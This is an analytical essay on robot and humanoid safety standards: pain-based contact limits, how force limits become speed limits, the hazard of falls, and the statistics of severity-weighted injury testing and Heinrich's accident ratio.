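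The new standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular application can be safe for contact. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper becomes dangerous with a knife. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, warns that even robots that lift only 3 kg can have very dangerous uses.

### How researchers measured pain

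The limits are based on pain because researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to measure how much force causes injury. For *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 in Mainz, including 40 metalworkers. A machine pressed a square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 cm² in area, against 29 places on the body. At most of them, the force rose each second by 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. Participants pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt, and the probe withdrew. The researchers measured each place three times.

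Half the participants felt pain in the jaw muscle at 15 newtons or less, and in the index fingertip at 58 or less. Pain thresholds varied widely between people, and those for the fingertip ranged from 35 newtons at the 10th percentile to 102 at the 90th. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference.

ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). About three quarters of people would therefore feel pain before the pressure reached the limit, so a robot that complies with the standard can still cause slight pain to most of the people it touches.

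The limits on force have a weaker basis. ISO took them from older literature, and Behrens and colleagues describe them as preliminary. To replace these limits, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg for impacts. They swung the pendulum a little faster each time until the participant said stop. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't brace themselves.

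For the breastbone, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 80 newtons for clamping and 110 for impact, compared with ISO chest limits of 140 and 280. Some of the difference may come from the small contact area, since the pendulum struck with a foam disc 3 cm across. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later trial with 37 people, also found that results varied considerably between studies because researchers had used different contact conditions.

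Pressure is even harder to measure. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz clamping test on 11 people with an identical probe. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs, and almost seven times as high on the abdomen. The sensor film did not cover the probe's corners, so both teams had to estimate the pressure there. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a study of 90 Korean men, reported results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues. If these lower figures are right, the ISO pressure limits are well above the point where contact starts to hurt.

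### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer can set a robot's speed much more easily than the force of a collision, so engineers convert force limits into speed limits. They treat the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass *m*ₕ at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *m*ᵣ*v* / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

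By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

The spring has stored that energy, which equals *F*²/2*k* when the force is *F*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce.

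For the chest, the specification's values are a force of 280 newtons for a brief impact, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, then μ is 13.3 kg and

*v* = 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) = 0.49 metres per second

The effective mass is the part of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision. ISO's rule of thumb is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, which gives about 87 kg for a fully loaded Agility Digit 5. ISO wrote the rule for robot arms, and a walking robot may bring more of its mass into the collision. The table gives the chest limit for several effective masses. The last column is for a person trapped against a wall.

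| Effective mass of robot | Brief impact | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 kg (small arm) | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.49 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 87 kg (loaded Digit 5) | 0.34 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Extremely heavy | 0.28 m/s | Close to zero |

These constants roughly agree with the results of Zanella and colleagues, who get about 0.88 metres per second for the small arm, 10% more than the table. Their figures for the abdomen, back and face closely match the ISO values, so they may have used a slightly different force or stiffness for the chest.

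China's new standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, but whether that is slow enough depends on the robot's weight. At that speed, a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg would hit a chest with 289 newtons, just over the ISO limit. A loaded Digit 5 would exceed the limit by almost half.

### Clamping and injury

ISO allows twice as much force in impacts shorter than half a second as in clamping. The experiments by Behrens and colleagues roughly support this. For blunt contact, their impact limits averaged 1.8 times their clamping limits, although the ratio was about 1.4 for the breastbone.

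Clamping is also more dangerous because the body part can't move away, so the flesh has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. ISO's method lowers the force limit for clamping but still treats the body part as free to move. For the 20 kg robot, this gives a speed limit of 0.24 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues think ISO's method may underestimate the risk, so they treat a trapped body part as immovable, which gives the limit of 0.20 metres per second in the table.

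Neither method accounts for motors that keep pushing after the collision. The robot that killed the die-casting operator in 1984 stalled against his chest and kept pressing. A robot that could trap someone needs a limit on motor force as well as speed, and a way for colleagues to free the person.

Pain usually starts at forces well below those that cause injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. Based on their figures for the breastbone, an impact there would start to cause injury at around 330 newtons. A collision at ISO's limit of 280 newtons would then hurt most people but probably not bruise them. The factor of three is uncertain because only one pilot study had examined the start of injury in several people.

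Researchers in the Mainz study also found 16 small bruises on ten people, mostly women, in 12,047 measurements. The first round of almost 2,900 measurements produced no bruises. If these measurements had been independent, the rule of three would put the chance of a bruise from one slow push at a person's own pain threshold below about 0.1%. But the ISO limits exceed most people's thresholds, and a robot that bumps into the same worker repeatedly may cause bruises that a single contact would not.

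### What the limits leave out

The head needs much lower limits than the chest, and ISO does not double the head's limits for brief impacts. For the face, the specification gives a maximum force of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. At those values, the robot with an effective mass of 20 kg could move at only 0.12 metres per second, a quarter of its chest limit. Pain in the skin is a poor guide to concussion or eye injuries. The Mainz researchers did not test the eyes or larynx because of the medical risk. Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so the team estimated its limits from those for the temple.

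A robot that can't detect which part of a person it might hit has to keep to the speed limit for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a small arm that might clamp someone's face should move no faster than 0.10 metres per second. At that speed, a humanoid would take 100 seconds to walk down a ten-metre aisle. The arm could move more than ten times as fast if the robot could detect that it would only hit, say, the abdomen of someone with room to recoil. But then the protection would depend on software that recognises body parts, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the robot's policy.

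The limits also have a gap for sharp objects. When pressure is the limiting factor, the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so halving the area halves the permissible speed. A humanoid might be within the limit when its forearm brushes against a worker, but far above it when it turns and the corner of a bin it is carrying hits them.

The limits do not cover falling loads either. The Mainz researchers left out feet because workers wear safety shoes. That is reasonable for a slow arm, but it offers little guidance on a heavy bin dropped from shoulder height.

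All these experiments used healthy adults of working age. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the German accident insurers' summary of the Mainz study, says the results can't readily be applied to sick people. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* adds children and elderly people to the groups for whom the limits may be wrong, which is a serious problem for robots used at home. A painless push could also knock a frail person over and break their hip.

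### When a humanoid falls

A robot stays within a contact limit by controlling its speed, which a humanoid doesn't do while falling. Cutting the humanoid's power may cause the fall.

Suppose a 70 kg robot, 1.7 metres tall, topples like a uniform pole. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres, which releases

70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

The chest limit for a brief impact corresponds to an energy of *F*²/2*k*, or 1.6 joules, about the energy of a one-kilogram bag dropped from 16 cm. The robot's fall releases around 370 times as much, and its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. Most of the energy would normally go into the floor and the robot, but even 1% of it would be several times the chest limit.

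If the robot crouched and lowered its centre of mass to 0.4 metres before losing its balance, the fall would still release about 275 joules. Padding would spread the force over a larger area, but it is unlikely to reduce the impact enough to make it safe. People are safe from a falling humanoid only if it rarely falls or they are out of its reach.

Engineers are therefore working on ways to stop a humanoid without dropping it. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of the safety supplier FORT Robotics, proposes that a robot calculate a safety zone around itself from its speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the friction of the floor. It would slow down or change its route before anyone entered the zone, and lower itself under control if it had to stop. It would also alert nearby workers, through devices they wear, milliseconds before it became unstable.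 The article reports no tests of these ideas, and FORT has a commercial interest in them.

A warning of a few milliseconds would not by itself give anyone time to react, but the fall also takes time. A 1.7-metre pole that starts from rest, leaning by 5 degrees, hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds. An alert worker could probably step away in that time, but someone kneeling to pick up a box might not be able to. A robot that trips while walking would fall faster than the pole.

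Testing is further advanced for ordinary collisions than for robot falls. The new ISO 10218-2 has an annex on how to validate applications that allow contact. Testers typically drive the robot into a force sensor mounted on a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, and use a film to record the pressure. A comparable test for falls would have to cover many directions and postures, and would measure how hard the robot lands but not how often it falls.

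### Combining a contact limit with a failure rate

A force or pressure limit alone would allow a robot to bump into the same worker every hour. Muttray and colleagues note that ISO 10218 tells designers to make contact as unlikely as possible, but they don't mention a maximum rate. An injury target has to cover both how often the robot hits people and how hard.

Force and pressure limits can raise a robot's acceptable failure rate by reducing the share of hazardous failures that injure someone. Suppose a robot's policy sometimes swings its arm into a person, and one in 20 of these errors causes an injury. A limiter that caps the arm's speed and force might reduce that to one in 1,000. Both shares are assumptions. The next table shows how many such errors the robot could make and still meet the like-for-like warehouse benchmark of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour.

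| Limiter | Share of errors that injure | Errors allowed | Error-free test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | One per 45,000 hours | 136,000 |
| Fails in 1 of 10 errors | 0.59% | One per 5,400 hours | 16,000 |
| Fails in 1 of 100 errors | 0.15% | One per 1,400 hours | 4,100 |
| Never fails | 0.1% | One per 900 hours | 2,700 |

A perfect limiter would let the policy make 50 times as many errors, and 50 robots working 20 hours a day could finish the test in three days instead of four and a half months. Most of this benefit remains if the limiter fails once in 100 errors. If it fails once in ten, the policy can make only about a sixth as many errors as with a perfect limiter. Engineers can rate the limiter's reliability separately, provided the limiter doesn't depend on the policy.

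The calculation also assumes that the limit suits the body part the robot hits. A speed that is safe for a chest may injure someone who bends down and is hit on the head. If 2% of collisions hit someone's head and half of those cause an injury, the share of errors that injure someone rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, which cancels most of the limit's benefit. Even with a perfect limiter, the robot could then make only one error per 10,000 hours.

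Falls need a separate failure rate because the limiter does not soften them. Suppose the warehouse allots half of the benchmark to falls, someone is within reach of the robot 10% of the time, and half of the falls at those times injure someone. One fall in 20 then causes an injury, so the robot may fall at most once per 91,000 hours. Supporting that figure would take 273,000 hours without a fall, or about nine months for the 50 robots. Keeping people at least 1.7 metres away would allow more falls, but the robot could then no longer work beside them.

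## Weighting harm by severity and the number of trials needed

A plain injury count gives a bruise and a death equal weight, so a robot that bruised two workers would look worse than one that killed somebody. Severity weights correct this by setting how much each kind of injury counts relative to others. But when rare, severe injuries make up much of the weighted total, measuring it can take hundreds of times as many hours as counting injuries.

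### How much different injuries count

British railways add up harm in fatalities and weighted injuries. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, counts one death as equal to eight serious injuries such as a broken leg or an amputation, 100 injuries that keep a worker off normal duties for more than a week, or 1,000 milder ones. Until January 2021, one death equalled ten major injuries, 200 injuries with more than three days' absence, or 1,000 milder ones. RSSB made the change mainly to match Britain's current rules on reporting injuries, according to its *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). A sprain that keeps a worker away for five days now counts a fifth as much as before, while one that keeps them away for ten days counts twice as much.

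Other regulators put a price on each injury. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing a death at $14.2 million. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, expresses the lost quality of life from a nonfatal injury as a fraction of that value. The fraction is 0.003 (about $43,000) for a minor injury and 0.593 (about $8.4 million) for a critical one, not counting medical bills and lost output. In Britain, HSE's money values imply that an injury with seven or more days off work counts as 0.02 of a death, twice the rail weight for a similar injury.

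The US fractions apply to the six levels of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to classify injuries. *AIS FAQs*, from AAAM, the medical association that publishes the scale, describes it as based on anatomy and severity, including the threat to life. The levels are ranks, so adding them up doesn't measure total harm. By the US fractions, a level 5 injury is about 200 times as bad as a level 1 injury, not five times.

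Health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. Ontario's technical safety regulator has reported harm from elevators and other devices this way since 2010. Veeramany and Mangalam (2014), in *Application of disability-adjusted life years to predict the burden of injuries*, give its formula:

DALYs = short-term weight × short-term duration + long-term weight × share that lasts × remaining years of life

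Each disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A death counts as 44.4 DALYs if the victim would otherwise have lived another 44.4 years. A sprain has a weight of 0.064 for two weeks, or 0.0025 DALYs. A concussion averages 0.8 DALYs, 97% of which comes from the one victim in 20 who never fully recovers.

The table shows how many injuries count as much as one death under each method.

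| Method | Mild injury | Intermediate injury | Very severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rail index | 1,000 | 100 (over a week off work) | 8 (broken leg or amputation) |
| US crash values | 333 (minor) | 21 (moderate) | 1.7 (critical) |
| Ontario DALYs | 18,000 (sprain) | 55 (concussion) | 1.4 (spinal cord injury) |

If a fleet of robots sprained 1,000 wrists, the harm would equal three deaths by the US values and about a twentieth of a death by Ontario's. This is partly because the US category of minor injuries includes some that last much longer than a sprain. But the choice of method still has a large effect on which robots pass.

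Some disagreements about weights are ethical. The Swiss railway engineers' formula gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Jack's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* describes British research in which the public valued preventing such accidents no more highly than preventing the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Deaths that inspire dread, such as dying in a fire, did not rate higher either. Weighting by age is also disputed. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. One economist objected that the idea had no sound rationale, and the commission dropped it in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

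### Whether permanent harm should count extra

The rail index gives the same weight to a broken arm that heals and a lost hand. The Abbreviated Injury Scale can also miss lasting harm, because an injury that poses little threat to life may never heal. Stigson, Gustafsson and colleagues followed 36,743 people for at least three years after they were injured in Swedish car crashes (*Differences in Long-term Medical Consequences Depending on Impact Direction Involving Passenger Cars*, 2015). Almost 12% had a permanent impairment, and 80% of the injuries that caused these impairments were at level 1, the mildest on the scale.

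Most of those injuries were whiplash, which robots will seldom cause, so the results for limbs are more relevant. In the same study, 24% of arm and hand injuries and 41% of leg and foot injuries left a permanent impairment, compared with 1.3% of cuts, bruises and burns. A robot that traps hands or drops bins on feet could therefore do far more lasting damage than one that bumps into people, even if both caused equally few deaths.

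The DALY formula counts permanent harm in its term for long-term disability. *Estimating global injuries morbidity and mortality* counts a disability as long-term if the person functions less well a year after the injury than at the time of it. A regulator could go further and, say, double the weight of any permanent injury. Sweden defines a serious road injury as one that causes permanent harm, and Trafikverket's *Analysis of road safety trends 2022* gives a national target of 25% fewer such injuries by 2030.

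The reason to count duration is that someone who loses a hand at 30 may live without it for 50 years, and a weight based on the first month ignores nearly all of that. The argument for an additional multiplier is that bruised workers recover while the manufacturer fixes the policy, but nobody can undo a permanent injury if the regulator later decides that the target was too loose. This is a reason to be especially careful with a new robot, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent multiplier. The DALY total already includes the lost years, so the multiplier would count them twice.

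Even without a multiplier, the weights are uncertain. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) compared standard weights, based largely on how panels rate descriptions of injuries, with reports from 29,770 injured people. The standard long-term weight for a broken foot was 0.026. Patients' reports a year after the injury gave a weight of 0.168 for those who had been admitted to hospital and 0.016 for those treated only in an emergency department. If the disability lasts for life, a weight of 0.168 counts the injury as 0.168 of a death. A foot broken by a dropped bin could therefore count about ten times as much under one of these weights as under another.

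For some very severe injuries, patients reported less disability than the standard weights assume. For a spinal cord injury at neck level, patients' reports gave a weight of 0.316, compared with the standard 0.589. People may adapt better than panels expect, or a short questionnaire may miss part of the harm. Many disabled people would object to using disability weights at all, because the weights treat a year of their lives as worth less than a year of someone else's.

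Counting remaining years also gives less weight to injuries to old people. A permanent injury at 80 might add only a tenth as many DALYs as the same injury at 25, which would be an odd way to judge a care robot. A regulator could avoid this by assuming the same remaining lifespan for every victim.

Swedish doctors usually need about three years before they can call an impairment permanent, and a manufacturer may have retrained its robots many times by then. It is better to give each injury the average long-term weight for its type as soon as it happens than to wait for its outcome. The average will be wrong for most individuals, but this matters little when judging a fleet.

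### A separate target for each class of injury

A regulator can avoid choosing weights by setting a separate limit for each class of injury. At the general US rates, the test for deaths takes about 180 million hours without a death, 700 times the 260,000 hours needed for recordable cases. If the robots injured people at the human rate, they would cause about 2,100 recordable cases before anyone could confirm the death rate.

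With a separate limit for each severity of injury, a robot can't make up for deaths by causing fewer bruises. The regulator can also approve a robot in stages, allowing a small fleet once the robot meets the limits for common injuries and a larger one as evidence about severe injuries accumulates.

The drawback is that a good robot has several chances to fail. A robot that causes minor, lost-time and fatal injuries at a quarter of the permitted rates has a 47% chance of passing each injury-free test, but only about a 10% chance of passing all three.

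Separate limits can also rule out a robot that most people would prefer, such as one that has half the death rate of human workers but causes 10% more bruises. To accept it, a regulator has to set a severity weight, the number of extra bruises that is acceptable to prevent one death.

### The variance of a weighted total

Suppose injuries of class *i* occur at a rate λ*ᵢ* per hour and have weight *wᵢ*. The weighted harm rate is

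H = Σ *wᵢ*λ*ᵢ*

If testers see *Nᵢ* injuries of each class in *T* hours, they estimate H as Σ*wᵢNᵢ*/*T*. Under the Poisson model, the variance of each count equals its mean, λ*ᵢT*. Multiplying a count by *wᵢ*/*T* multiplies its variance by *wᵢ*²/*T*². If the classes are independent, their variances add up:

variance = Σ (*wᵢ*²/*T*²) × λ*ᵢT* = Σ *wᵢ*²λ*ᵢ* / *T*

The weights are squared in the variance but not in H, so an injury that counts 5,000 times as much as a bruise contributes 25 million times as much variance. For a standard error that is a fraction *r* of H, the test has to last

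*T* = Σ *wᵢ*²λ*ᵢ* / (*r*²H²)

In this example, a robot injures people at the average rates for all US work. A minor case has a weight of 1, a case with days away from work has a weight of 10, and a death has a weight of 5,000. The rates in the table are per 200,000 hours.

| Class | Cases (λ) | Weight (*w*) | *w*λ | *w*²λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lost-time | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
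| Fatal | 0.0033 | 5,000 | 16.5 | 82,500 |
| Total | 2.3033 | | 26 | 82,581.5 |

For a standard error of 10%, *r* is 0.1, so the test needs 82,581.5 / (0.01 × 26²), or about 12,200 blocks of 200,000 hours, which is 2.4 billion hours in total. A plain count reaches a 10% standard error after 100 injuries, which takes 8.7 million hours, so weighting makes the test about 280 times as long. Ten thousand robots working full-time hours would finish the plain count in about five months. The weighted test would take them 122 years, and they would kill about 40 people in that time.

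The next table shows how the extra hours depend on how much of the total comes from deaths. The last column gives the number of deaths expected during the test.

| Weights (minor, lost-time, death) | Deaths' share of H | Hours for a 10% standard error | Times a plain count | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1% | 8.7 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.005, 0.1, 1 | 4% | 28 million | 3 | 0.5 |
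| 0.003, 0.047, 1 | 7% | 49 million | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 1 | 26% | 413 million | 48 | 7 |
| 1, 10, 5,000 | 63% | 2.4 billion | 280 | 40 |

Weights of 0.005, 0.1 and 1 require about three times as many hours as a plain count, but they probably give lost-time cases too much weight. British railways used to give a major injury a weight of 0.1, and many lost-time cases are only sprains and cuts. Using the current rail weights for milder injuries, 0.001 and 0.01, would require 48 times as many hours as a plain count. If one lost-time case in ten were a serious injury with the current weight of one eighth, the multiple would be about 22. The weights of 0.003 and 0.047 are the US fractions for minor and moderate injuries.

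Early results can be badly misleading when deaths account for most of the weighted harm. A fleet that had run for 10 million hours would have an 85% chance of having killed nobody. With the weights of 1, 10 and 5,000, its estimated weighted harm would then be about 9.5 instead of the true 26, and the apparent standard error would be only 13% because the calculation would include no variance from deaths. A single death would raise the estimate to about 110. A cautious analyst could add the rule-of-three upper bound for deaths to the 9.5, but the total would then be about 310, almost all of it from deaths that had not occurred.

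The severity of a single kind of accident can also vary a great deal. Jack mentions two British train crashes, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, that were similar in many ways but killed seven and 31 people respectively. In general, weighting lengthens a test by a factor equal to the average squared weight of an injury divided by the square of the average weight.

By this rule, measuring the harm from concussions by waiting to see which ones are permanent would take about 19 times as many concussions as counting them. Assigning each concussion the average of 0.8 DALYs avoids the need for those extra cases, but it assumes that people injured by the robot recover as often as the patients used to calculate the average.

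A sensible compromise is to combine nonfatal injuries into a weighted total and set a separate limit for deaths. If minor injuries have a weight of 1 and lost-time injuries a weight of 10, estimating the total with a 10% standard error requires 18 million hours, about twice as many as a plain count. Ten thousand robots could accumulate those hours in 11 months. The death rate remains just as hard to measure, but its uncertainty no longer obscures a clear result for nonfatal injuries.

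### From road tests to robot trials

The best-known statement of this problem is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed people no more often than American drivers did. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. They concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before launch.

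Testing a robot against the US death rate at work takes more than 16 times as many hours as the equivalent test for driving, because an hour of work is much less deadly than an hour of driving. The driving test takes 275 million miles, or 11 million hours at 25 mph. A company that already has customers can collect data quickly. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated a decade earlier. But a company can't collect that much evidence before exposing its first customer to the risk.

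Simulation can produce trials much faster. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) simulated 30,000 pick-and-place attempts by robot arms in less than 14 hours on one workstation. Kim spread 20,000 of them evenly across conditions such as the object's weight and the number of obstacles, and ran the other 10,000 under conditions where the robot had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, since these give the most information about where it starts to fail.

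This is a good way to find faults, but it falls well short of showing that a robot meets an injury target. Each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds, so all 30,000 took no more than 125 hours. Even with no failures, they would only have shown a failure rate below one in 10,000 attempts. A robot that makes 100 grasps an hour could still fail once every 100 hours. Of the actual attempts, 43% failed, but that doesn't predict the failure rate in a real warehouse, because Kim deliberately chose many difficult conditions.

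Kim also tested seven AI models in 68 simulated industrial scenarios, and all of them failed every time. One model had scored 97.65% on a standard benchmark in a different simulator. Kim blames the change of simulator, though the industrial tasks were probably also unfamiliar to the model. A score from one simulator may be a poor guide to performance in another, let alone in a real building.

Kim's proposed approval rule requires at least 92% successful grasps, no more than 3% dropped objects and no collisions. A robot that avoided collisions in all 68 scenarios could still collide in up to 4.3% of similar attempts, or about four times an hour at 100 attempts an hour. The simulated collisions involve objects, so they don't show how often anyone would be hurt.

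### Getting more from each trial

Testers can save time by staging a dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose someone crouches behind a pallet in the robot's path once per 1,000 hours. If testers stage this 300 times with a dummy and the robot notices it every time, the chance that the robot fails to notice is below about 1%, so the hazard rate is below one per 100,000 hours. Confirming this in ordinary operation would take 300,000 hours.

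This approach needs far fewer trials, but it depends on knowing how often people crouch behind pallets and on the dummy being a fair substitute for a person. The test also covers only the situations its designers thought to include. If they left out people on ladders, the test would not reveal that a robot walks into them.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also save time, because testers review the evidence as it comes in and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The limit in the dropped-bin example was one hazardous failure per 50,000 hours. An ordinary test would have to last about 526,000 hours, and allow five failures, to give a robot with a quarter of that failure rate a 95% chance of passing and a robot at the limit only a 5% chance.

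A sequential test with the same error rates passes a robot after 196,000 hours without a failure. Each failure adds 92,000 hours to the required time, and the test rejects a robot that fails three times in the first 81,000 hours. The better robot would finish in about 330,000 hours on average, a reduction of nearly 40%. This reduction is useful but far too small to shorten a test from centuries to months.

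### Planning for the consequences of a failure

A manufacturer can also reduce weighted harm without making failures rarer, by having the robot fail where it will do less damage. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose that a robot choose its path by adding up two costs:

path cost = movement cost + *w* × Σ (chance of hitting something if the robot fails × severity)

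At each point on the path, the sum covers everything nearby that the robot, its load or the contents of its load might hit. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a corridor would hold it on the side of its body away from the person. The method assumes that failures will happen and does not estimate how often. It lowers the share of failures that injure someone but does not lower the failure rate.

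Nguyen and colleagues tested it on four simulated paths for an arm carrying an object over a table. They gave some items on the table a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2, and estimated the chance of a hit from how much the carried object and each item overlapped when seen from above. They then simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object at a random moment.

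| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths, but it badly underestimated the differences between them. Path 2 did 14 times as much harm as path 3, although their predicted harm differed by less than a fifth. Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few hits on high-severity items could have changed the results a lot.

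The choice of *w*, which sets how much movement the robot will accept to avoid harm, matters as much as the severity weights. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1, and at that value a robot following the formula would have taken path 2, the most harmful path. Raising *w* to 1.2 would have switched the robot to path 3, which needs only 6% more movement.

The extra movement could be well worth it for a robot near people. In the example with weights of 1, 10 and 5,000, cutting deaths by 90% would lower the weighted harm from 26 to about 11. It would also cut the variance by 90%, so testers could measure the total to the same absolute accuracy in about 250 million hours instead of 2.4 billion. But they could rely on the shorter test only with good evidence that deaths had fallen, which a simulation of objects dropped on a table does not provide.

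## Using minor incidents to predict severe harm

A fleet of robots that would need centuries to show how rarely it kills anyone could log thousands of minor bumps in a few years. If a stable fraction *p* of those bumps led to severe injuries, the manufacturer would not have to wait for the severe ones:

severe harm rate = minor incident rate × *p*

American work as a whole has about 700 recordable cases for every death. If the same ratio held for robots, 50 robots could establish an upper limit on their death rate in under nine months by testing for recordable cases. Testing for deaths directly would take them 500 years to establish the same limit. This saving in time depends entirely on knowing *p*.

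### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known value of *p* comes from H. W. Heinrich's textbook *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury.

Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich counted as a major injury any case that an employer reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, while his minor injuries needed only first aid. His major injuries are therefore roughly equivalent to today's recordable cases, though many safety managers take them to be deaths or something close to it. With 700 recordable cases per death, his ratio of one major injury per 330 accidents implies one death per 230,000 accidents.

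Nobody has found Heinrich's data. His first three editions mention only an "absorbing study", and the fourth, published 28 years after the first, gives its size as over 5,000 cases. Manuele doubts that such a database existed, because more than 4,500 of the cases would have had to be accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives much larger counts, with 1,666 major and 48,334 minor injuries among 550,000 accidents. The injuries add up to exactly 50,000, which leaves exactly 500,000 other accidents, so someone probably calculated at least some of these figures from round totals.

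Heinrich also changed what the ratio described, from 330 accidents with the same cause in the first edition to 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person by the third. Manuele objects that a builder who steps backwards into an open hole on the tenth floor does not have a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt, which means that *p* has to depend on the hazard.

Later researchers found different ratios of minor to major injuries. Heinrich's ratio was 29 to 1. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version with a ratio of 10 to 1, and INCLEAN's *Heinrich's theory of accident causation* reports that a study of rebuilding after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake found 5 to 1. Some of the difference may come from definitions, but a manufacturer's choice of ratio could change its estimate of severe harm almost sixfold.

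### Whether minor and severe injuries share causes

Many safety programmes assume that reducing minor injuries will also reduce severe ones. Heinrich encouraged this assumption by writing that accidents without injury and major injuries usually have the same main causes. If the ratio of minor to severe injuries were fixed, both would fall at the same rate, but in the United States they have not. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that the rate of recordable cases fell by 65% between 1993 and 2016, from 8.5 to 3.0 per 100 full-time workers, yet deaths in 2016 were at an eight-year high. Between 2016 and 2024, the recordable rate fell another 23%, to 2.3, while the death rate fell only 8%, from 3.6 to 3.3 per 100,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

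These figures imply about 830 recordable cases per death in 2016 and 700 in 2024. Using the 2016 value of *p* for 2024 would have underestimated deaths by about 16%, a fairly small error. National totals average over millions of workers in a mix of jobs that changes slowly, but one fleet of robots doing one job could have a very different *p*.

Severe injuries come from a different mix of hazards than minor ones. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* shows that transport was involved in 40% of deaths but less than 9% of non-fatal injuries. Mistakes by third parties accounted for 26% of the deaths, a significantly higher share than for non-fatal injuries. A robot is a third party to the people around it, so their minor injuries may not reliably predict how often it would kill them.

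Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used data from 27,446 American mines to test whether accidents at a mine predicted a death there the following year. The table shows how much one extra incident multiplied the odds of a death.

| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
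|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Milder reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent link between minor incidents and severe harm arose because large mines have more accidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for this, ordinary injuries did not detectably help predict severe harm. Events without injury still helped a little, probably because mines only have to report dangerous ones, such as fires, roof falls and hoist failures. A log of every light contact between a robot and a person would be more like the milder injuries, so it may not help predict severe harm either.

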